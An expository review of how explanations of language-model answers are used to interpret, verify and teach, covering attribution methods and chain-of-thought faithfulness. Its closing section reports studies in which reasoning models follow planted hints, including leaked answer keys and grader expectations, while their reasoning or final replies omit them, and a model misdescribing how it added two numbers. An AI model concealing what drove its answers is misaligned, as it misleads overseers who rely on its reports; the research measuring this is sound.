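# Using explanations to interpret, verify and teach language models

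## Explanations and the three uses made of them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It builds an answer by picking likely words one after another. When a task has a fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, the model gives each label a probability, and the most likely label is the answer. Researchers call the answer a prediction in both cases. The model computes it from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and people want explanations because nobody can simply read the reasons for a prediction off those weights.

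An explanation of a language model's answer is anything offered as the reason for it, such as a few highlighted words of the question, a sentence that begins with "because", a page of reasoning, or a proof. People use explanations to interpret how a model reached its answer, to verify whether the answer is right, and to teach a model to reason better on new questions. A central question in much of the research is whether an explanation has to be faithful, which means that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Interpretation clearly requires faithfulness, but it is less obvious whether verification and teaching do.

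Part of the difficulty is that the word "why" is ambiguous. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) treat explanations as what a person would write if asked why an input has its label. That question is about the world and has an answer even if no model has ever seen the input, whereas the question of why a particular model chose the label is about the model. In *Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanations of model predictions from explanations of other things, such as events. The same sentence can answer either question, and its wording may not show which.

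### A question about students

Ye and Durrett (2022) built a small artificial dataset for *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* that makes the differences easy to see. In one passage, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary.

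Every passage in the dataset has this shape. A program draws names from a pool of 50, picks two verbs and two professions from pools of 30 each, and writes one two-sentence chain for each of the four combinations. This symmetry is meant to block shortcuts. A model that used only the verb could not choose between Mary and James, and one that used only the profession could not choose between Mary and Christopher. Sound reasoning has to combine two facts, in this case that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, so the correct explanation is known with a certainty that is rare for real questions. The task is harder than it looks, since RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, needed roughly 500 training examples to master it.

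### The forms an explanation takes

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input word contributed to the answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, a survey of explainable AI, write it as a list of numbers a₁, …, a_N for an input of N words. A positive score counts towards the answer, a negative one against it, and the size gives the strength. One simple method deletes or masks a word and watches the model's confidence:

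aₙ = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x̃ₙ)

Here x is the input, ŷ the model's answer, and x̃ₙ the input with its n-th word altered. If masking "student" in the sentence about Danielle cut the probability of "Mary" from 0.8 to 0.3, the word would score 0.5. Scores for single words do not capture the answer's dependence on a match between "student" in the question and "student" in the passage. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore also describes attributions to pairs of words, with a score aᵢⱼ for each pair.

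Free-text explanations can bring in knowledge that the input lacks. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a racing dog on a track, which contradicts the statement that the dog is running around its yard. Highlighting could only mark "track" and "yard", while a sentence can add that race tracks are not usually in people's yards.

A model can write such text before or after its answer. In the predict-then-explain order it first draws an answer from the input and then an explanation z from both:

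ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, ŷ)

For the question about students the output is "Mary, because" followed by the two facts. In the explain-then-predict order the facts come first and the answer is conditional on them:

z ∼ p(z | x), then ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x, z)

An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer, but the formula does not guarantee that it does. The formula conditions the answer on the input x as well as the explanation, so the answer may depend on x alone.

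A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Formally, it follows the same order as explain-then-predict, and Sun gives it the same equation. The two differ in origin, because researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to raise accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and text that people could inspect was a by-product. Reasoning models routinely write long chains of thought because developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

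The strictest form is a formal derivation. Ye's *Research Statement* describes a method in which the model translates a problem into a formal specification and an automated theorem prover solves it. For the passage above, the specification would contain facts such as hangs_out(Mary, Danielle) and student(Danielle), and the query would be for any x who hangs out with some y such that student(y). The prover's derivation records exactly how the answer follows from the specification, but it doesn't cover the translation, which the model does and can still get wrong.

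### Faithful, plausible, factual, consistent

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP), distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations, a distinction that later work often returns to. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this situation. The judge could not find the problem by examining the explanation more closely, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand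 the model and not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. The practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Six years later, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and every test relies on a stand-in for it.

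Two further properties concern the explanation's content. Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual when its statements are grounded in the input text, and consistent when the answer follows from the explanation. Their definition of factual uses the word "faithfully" to mean faithful to the passage, not to the model. When an explanation draws on general knowledge, as with the race track, its statements must also be true of the world to count as factual. Ye and Durrett assess consistency as a human reader would perceive it, so it is close to plausibility, but a reader can find an explanation convincing even when the answer does not follow from it.

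An explanation can have some of these four properties and lack others. Suppose a model's answer depends on an internal count of names, but the count is faulty and comes out highest for Mary. The model answers "Mary", which happens to be right. Someone might offer any of the following explanations.

| Explanation of "Mary" | Faithful | Plausible | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is the most frequent name in the passage. | yes | no | no | no |
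| Mary agrees with Kevin, and Kevin is a student. | no | yes, to a hasty reader | no | no |
| Kevin is a student and Matthew is a plumber. | no | no | yes | no |
| Mary hangs out with every student in the world. | no | no | no | yes |
| Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. | no | yes | yes | yes |

The remark about name frequency is false, because Mary occurs once in the passage and Danielle twice, and it would persuade nobody. But it is the only entry that would help an engineer find the fault. The correct explanation of the answer passes every check except the comparison with the model itself.

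### What an interpreter, a verifier and a teacher do

Suppose now that some other model has answered "Mary" and added that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle.

An interpreter treats this as a hypothesis about the model and looks for ways to test it. If the model joined those two facts, swapping Danielle's and Thomas's professions should change its answer from Mary to James, while making Kevin a plumber should not change it. Inputs changed to run such tests are called counterfactual inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) generalizes this idea, arguing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation, and the improvement measures the explanation's simulatability. The model's answer doesn't have to be right. If a model answered "James"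 because it had mixed up the two professions, the interpreter would want an explanation that contained the same mix-up.

A verifier looks up the two statements in the passage and finds both, and together they make "Mary" the right answer. The verifier doesn't need to learn anything about the model to do this. The same lookup catches errors. When asked who calls a governor in another passage of the dataset, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas". The answer follows from the explanation, but Nicholas is a musician in that passage, and the right answer was Matthew.

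Few questions can be checked this clearly, and a false explanation doesn't prove the answer false, because a model can correctly answer "Mary" but cite the wrong facts. Often there are only signs that an answer is right or wrong. A calibrator is a small separate model that uses these signs to estimate whether another model's answer is correct. This makes selective prediction possible, where a system answers only the questions it is most likely to get right.

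Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, hold that explanations help people who take advice from an AI system only to the extent that they let them verify it. They call the faithfulness of explanations "largely irrelevant". For example, a person told only that a maze has a way through must either trust the system or solve the maze, but a person shown a highlighted path can trace it, regardless of how the system found it. They compare this with NP-complete problems, where a solution may take very long to find but is quick to check. The comparison also shows a limit, since a highlighted path that runs into a wall does not prove that no path exists. Their claim covers only decisions on individual cases, and they grant that faithful explanations may well help with debugging or with predicting how a model will generalise.

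A teacher gives the explanation to a learner. The teacher can put the passage, question, explanation and answer in the learner's prompt, ahead of a new question about other people and professions. This is in-context learning, in which the learner picks up the task from such examples without any change to its weights. The teacher can also train the learner's weights on many such texts, which is called distillation when another model wrote them. In both cases, the measure of success is how well the learner answers new questions. A person may have written the explanation, in which case there is no model for it to be faithful to.

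Recent evidence supports this view. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations from different sources into the prompts of four models and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. On classification tasks, explanations from a separate language model typically helped the most. Choosing explanations written by the model being prompted according to their measured faithfulness improved accuracy only slightly on average. The examples in the prompts were questions that this model had originally got wrong, and its explanations for the correct answers helped more on average than its explanations for its own wrong answers. However, the two faithfulness measures often disagreed, so the result is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself than about those measures.

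### Three relations

Interpreting depends on how an explanation relates to the model, verifying on how it relates to the truth of the answer, and teaching on how it relates to the learner. An explanation's success in one use is poor evidence that it will succeed in another.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions. The highlights help users verify answers, but by design they contain no information about how the model decides.

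A faithful explanation can also mislead its reader. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examined classifiers made of two parts, a selector that picks words from the input and a predictor that sees only those words. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because they are the predictor's only input. But the selector might already have determined the answer and encoded it in the pattern of its selection, regardless of what the words meant. To test this, they trained another classifier to predict the model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system on film reviews, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the signal, but nothing in the design rules it out, so a reader who assumes that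 the decision was based on the meaning of the selected words could be wrong.

The value of an explanation for teaching depends on what information the learner already has. Hase and Bansal point out that a large model may already have the information an explanation would add, or be able to infer it from the input, in which case even a flawless explanation teaches it nothing.

The line between verifying and interpreting is the least clear. Someone who cannot check an answer directly may instead judge the process that produced it. If a faithful attribution shows that the answer "Mary" hardly depended on the word "student", a reader has reason to doubt the answer without knowing the right one. This kind of verification requires explanations faithful enough to distinguish good processes from bad. Fok and Weld acknowledge it as the best case for explanations that describe a model's process, but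 see little experimental evidence that it helps people. A calibrator might do better because it can learn from data which features of a process are associated with errors.

### Where the division comes from

Researchers were interested in explanations as a way to help people check predictions before current language models existed. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) generated justifications for users with no machine-learning expertise and found that these significantly helped people decide whether predictions were accurate.

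In a 2021 review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović explicitly distinguished three uses. Their division is narrower than interpreting, verifying and teaching because it covers only explanations that people write for correct labels. Researchers used these explanations as extra supervision for a task, to train models to explain their own predictions, and to evaluate how plausible model-generated explanations are. The first two uses are both forms of teaching, and none of the three involves checking an individual answer. In the same month, Hase and Bansal subdivided teaching by the role the explanation plays. It can be a target that the model learns to produce, an input that it reads, or a prior, meaning a constraint on which weights the learning process favours.

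Xi Ye's research programme, much of it with Greg Durrett at the University of Texas at Austin, combined checking and teaching. Ye sorts the work into two paradigms. The first intervenes after the model has made a prediction, adjusting confidence in the answer according to how reliable the reasoning in its explanation looks. The second demonstrates reasoning to the model by supplying explanations along with correct answers. The first paradigm built on work published in 2021, which tested attribution methods on realistic counterfactual inputs to see whether the model behaved as the attributions suggested. The calibrators built on attributions came after that evidence. A talk by Ye (2024), *Steering Textual Reasoning with Explanations*, kept the two-part order, moving from assessing a model's robustness to teaching it to reason. There are three uses if the counterfactual tests are counted as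 a separate use as well as groundwork for calibration.

The list of applications has grown since. Dhaini and colleagues count explanations as context in prompts, as training data, as synthetic material for building better reasoners, as justifications for human readers, and as documents for audits. Audits are hard to place among the three uses, because an auditor may want to know both whether a decision was right and how the system reached it. Chains of thought raise the same difficulty for ordinary users, because a single text improves the model's accuracy, gives readers steps to check, and looks like a record of what the model did. Sun notes that a coherent and plausible chain of thought may still rationalise an answer after the fact.

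## Interpreting a prediction from the input words it depended on

Scoring each word by masking it alone is unreliable when several words support the same prediction. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", masking either one may hardly change the model's confidence, so both score near zero even though together they determined the prediction. The best-known attribution methods therefore use many versions of the input with several words changed at once.

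### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME assumes that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input, where a linear formula can approximate it.

1. Choose random subsets of the words in the text and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on each shortened text and record the probability it gives to the answer under study.
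3. Weight each shortened text by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, with close texts counting for more.
5. Read off the coefficient of each word as its score.

Formally, LIME picks the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model, x the original text, z a shortened text, and z′ a list of ones and zeros marking which words z keeps. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as texts get further from the original. The term Ω penalises complexity, and for text it limits the number of words with non-zero scores to K, so that a person can understand the result.

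Suppose a review consists of the words "not bad" and a model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. With two words there are only four possible texts, so no sampling is needed. Let each deleted word halve the weight, which is what the formula gives if D² is the number of deleted words and σ² is about 1.44. (Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text, but a count is easier to follow.)

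| Text | Model's probability of "positive" | Weight | Value of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.1 + 0.5 × [not] + 0.2 × [bad], where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent. Its weighted squared error is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.09, and no other choice of the three numbers gives a smaller error. LIME would report a score of 0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "bad".

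Both words count as evidence for a positive review, which is reasonable for this text. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats "bad" as positive in general, when "bad" alone gets 0.1. A linear formula cannot express that two words together mean something neither means alone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

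Sampling adds a second source of error for longer texts. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so LIME has to sample them, and different samples can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. The highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. The team also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each one used, at most ten for any one input. LIME recovered over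 90 percent of those words on average.

### SHAP and integrated gradients

LIME's weights are chosen by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead derived scores from three requirements. The scores must add up to the model's output, absent words must get zero, and a word's score must never fall when a change to the model makes that word matter more. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists had devised for dividing a payoff among players, satisfy all three. The resulting method is SHAP.

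A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. In the example, adding "not" first moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. Adding it after "bad" moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of +0.8. The average is 0.35, and the same calculation gives "bad" 0.05. The two scores sum to 0.4, the difference in probability between the full text and the empty one. LIME gave scores of 0.5 and 0.2 from the same four probabilities, so a score must be interpreted in terms of the method that produced it.

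Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore added up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the input x:

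IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. Neither that baseline nor the points between it and the input correspond to real sentences.

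Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Still, axioms do not settle which method to use. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

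### Scores for pairs of words

Pairwise scores can capture a match between a word in the question and a word in the passage. One source of these scores is attention, which passes information between word positions in a language model. Each layer computes a weight for every link from one position to another. Attention attribution, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies integrated gradients to these links by scaling all the weights up from zero to their actual values and adding up the gradients along the way.

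Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, saw a flaw in this. Higher layers compute their attention from what lower layers produce, so forcing all of them to change at once may distort the gradients. Their layer-wise version scales the attention in one layer at a time and lets the model compute the rest as usual. For layer i, with attention weights Aᵢ, the scores are

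Aᵢ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(D, αAᵢ)/∂Aᵢ dα

where D is the input and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Summing over all layers gives a score sᵢⱼ for each pair of words.

### A highlight as a claim about other inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. It follows, according to Ye and colleagues, that someone who sees a highlighted word will take it to mean that the answer might change if the word were different. Researchers can test that claim by running the model on these counterfactual inputs.

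Their test has four steps. The researcher first states a hypothesis about the model, for instance that it compares two particular words, and then assembles a small set of realistic counterfactual inputs that would support or refute it. Next, the researcher predicts the model's behaviour on that set using only the explanation of the original input, and finally compares the prediction with what the model does. The inputs need to be realistic because a model's response to a question with half its words missing provides little evidence of how it handles complete questions.

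One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The question is about two films, the passage describes each as a documentary, and a RoBERTa model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients gives high scores to both occurrences of "documentary". So does DiffMask, a method that learns which words it can mask without changing the answer. A natural reading is that the model found the two words and compared them. The layer-wise pairwise scores look much less sensible, because they put the weight on links involving the question and almost none on "documentary".

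If the model compared the films, changing one or both instances of "documentary" to "romance" should change its answer to "no", but it answered "yes" in all three cases. The word-level highlights looked plausible but were wrong, and the odd-looking pairwise scores better predicted the model's behavior.

### How well attributions predicted behaviour

Ye and colleagues repeated this for 50 yes/no questions, each with four versions. They marked the words stating the property each question asked about and swapped them around. For example, they marked "French" and "German" in a question about whether two astronauts are both from Germany. They counted a question as sensitive if the model's answer changed on any version. To predict sensitivity from an attribution, they added up the scores on the marked words, or on all pairs that included a marked word, and checked whether the total exceeded a threshold.

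A second experiment used 50 "bridge" questions, in which one clause identifies something that the main question then asks about. A model can often ignore the clause. One model was asked what government position was held by a woman described in the clause. It relied only on the words "what government position", and adding a sentence about Hillary Clinton changed its answer to "United States secretary". The third experiment used 276 questions from adversarial SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain deliberately misleading sentences. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which each method correctly predicted whether the answer would change.

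| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 52 | 56 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64 | 66 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72 | 74 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72 | 76 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72 | 72 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66 | 68 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs, by masking) | 56 | 62 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66 | 72 | 69.4 |
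| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84 | 78 | 70.0 |

Attributions gave more information than the model's own confidence about how the model would behave on inputs it had not yet seen, which also makes them candidates for use in a calibrator. I am less sure of the paper's broader conclusion that pairwise attributions are better suited to reading comprehension.

<br>

On the yes/no questions, only the team's own pairwise method beat the word-level methods, and the other two pairwise methods did worse than LIME. The team's method led by six questions out of 50 on the yes/no questions and by one on the bridge questions.

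The accuracies are also optimistic because Ye and colleagues used the threshold that gave each method its best result, whereas a user would have to fix the threshold in advance. A second measure, how often a sensitive question gets a higher total than an insensitive one, needs no threshold. On the yes/no questions, the layer-wise method scored 87.9 percent on this measure and integrated gradients scored 75.2 percent. The question sets were small because the team built them by hand, and they left out questions whose passages never state the property explicitly. Every method also missed some of the model's behaviour. Shuffling the paragraphs of a passage often changed the model's answer, probably because the model had learned where answers tend to occur, and a score attached to a word cannot show that.

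A theoretical result limits how far anyone can generalise from these successes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a class of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near an input. These methods satisfy a property called completeness, which, for a model with a single input feature, forces the feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If a lending model gives 0.8 at an applicant's credit score and 0.3 at the baseline, the attribution is 0.5 regardless of whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower the output.

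The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not contradict the finding that SHAP and integrated gradients beat the majority guess by 20 points on one RoBERTa model. It does mean that a method that succeeds on one model may fail on another. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running the model many times on the inputs of interest can work better than an attribution. In the film example, three runs were enough. Attributions are more useful when there are too many possible changes to try and the interpreter needs to know where to start.

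### Attributions for large generative models

Recent work provides stronger evidence for the case for interactions than the 50 yes/no questions. According to *SPEX* (2025), a general framework for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 input features, whereas SPEX handles around a thousand by assuming that few interactions matter. It still needs some 20,000 model runs for an input of 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold. The researchers observed that when a large group of words matters jointly, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. They therefore fitted decision trees, which capture such nested patterns well, to the model's outputs on masked inputs. Across four datasets, including HotpotQA with a Llama model, ProxySPEX predicted outputs on new masked inputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than scores for single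 features. However, masked inputs are not realistic counterfactuals, so this is evidence about a narrower kind of behaviour than Ye and colleagues tested.

The question of which input words a prediction depended on is also ambiguous for generative models. A classifier has one output to explain, but a generative model's earlier words become input for its later ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but someone asking where the meaning of "noir" came from is looking for "black". Either attribution can be correct, depending on what is being asked.

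Scoring only the prompt, rather than also scoring the model's own earlier words, makes a large difference in practice. On 120 short factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words took 29 percent of the attribution and the user's question 25 percent, with most of the rest on formatting markers. Restricting the scores to the prompt replaced about half of the five top-ranked prompt words. An engineer tracing an invented fact in a summary could therefore see high scores on the summary's own earlier words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. The scores also violated completeness, the axiom that they should add up to the change in output. In a model that routes each word to a few of many subnetworks, they left a large part of that change unaccounted for. The rankings still beat random ones on 91 percent of targets when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked words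 first, so a method can be useful even when it violates its own axiom.

One response is to follow influence through the generated text instead of choosing between the prompt and the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that does this. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the method did better than direct attribution in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11 percent on average.

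Those tests, like most in this literature, alter the input and measure how the output changes, and their results depend heavily on the alteration. Two common versions are comprehensiveness, where removing the highest-scoring words should change the output a lot, and sufficiency, where keeping only those words should change it little. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in a popular variant that treats each score as the probability of keeping or removing a word. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so it does better on both without ranking the words any better. Once they equalised the expected number of words kept or removed, no method dominated on sufficiency.

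*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the sentences selected by attribution has a limited effect on generated biographies, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. A small change after removal may therefore reflect the model's memory rather than a poor attribution.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses such concerns in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a stated family of changes if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a tolerance, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Gradient methods fail the first condition because sensitivity to tiny changes does not match the effect of large ones. Masking fails the second unless the model saw masked text in training.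 Swapping "documentary" for "romance" comes closer to meeting the second because the result is still an ordinary passage.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests attributions without removing input words, by constructing cases where the answer shows which source the model used. For example, a passage might state falsely that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" relied on memory. If a second passage places the club in Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used. An accurate attribution should point to the same source.

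Across five language models, integrated gradients and plain attention weights were of little use for this in most settings. The best results came from a method that derives its highlights from the attention components most important for using the passage. Every method became less accurate as passages grew longer, and every method was biased by passage position. Integrated gradients and word-by-word masking favoured the passage nearer the question, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Sun adds that highlights can do well on the usual faithfulness tests and still be poor indicators of which source a model used. A more direct way to test whether an answer came from a particular document is to change the relevant fact in that document and ask again.

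## Interpreting a prediction from the model's own account

Another way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. The reply is in ordinary language and can describe a rule or a comparison, which a list of word scores cannot. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produced the answer, without looking up the weights or internal values behind that answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, therefore argues that the explanation is just another output and has no special authority. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they appear to explain.

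Training does not remove the problem. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and later training usually rewards replies that people find helpful or that end in a correct answer. Neither stage checks an explanation against the computation it describes. The most likely explanation is often the one a person would have given, but a model may not work the way a person does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough lookup, something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", with features for calculating the sum. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

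Sarkar illustrates the harm with two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were.

The argument is weaker for a chain of thought, because that text is part of the model's input when it computes the answer. But the chain can still omit things that affected the answer, and the model can compute the answer without using the chain. Researchers test for these two failures with different interventions.

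### Planting a cue in the question

Researchers can test whether a model's account of its answer is complete by adding a misleading cue to the question and checking whether the account mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified the chosen option on its merits. When the cues favoured wrong answers, accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent.

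Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

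Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the model a four-option question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Five of the hints were text. They consisted of a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own supposed answer from an earlier conversation, metadata containing an answer key, a statement of what an automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained by unauthorised access to the key. The sixth moved the target option to the top of the list. Over 498 questions, the text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the score is

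acknowledgement rate = influenced cases where the chain acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

Young made the decision in step 4 in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched each chain for telltale words, such as "professor", and three other models voted on the chains where it found none. Overall, the first method gave a rate of 69.7 percent and the second gave 82.6 percent.

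| Model | Word search and vote (%) | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
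| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Models differ widely, and their size explains little of the difference. But Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so a published rate for a model means little without the counting rule. The word search accepts a chain of thought that mentions the professor only briefly. It gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint, while the stricter judge gave 53.9 percent.

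The rate also depends on the hint. By the stricter judge, models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent of cases and the unauthorised key in 79.4 percent. Young cites another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Models may well be more likely to mention a hint that looks improper than one that looks like ordinary help. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which is one likely reason DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Chen's. Young also suggests that the model may have changed since the earlier test and that the newer judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

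Someone who reads only the final reply is much less likely to learn about the hint. A word search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but 28.6 percent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise if a model has learned to write short justifications for the option it chose.

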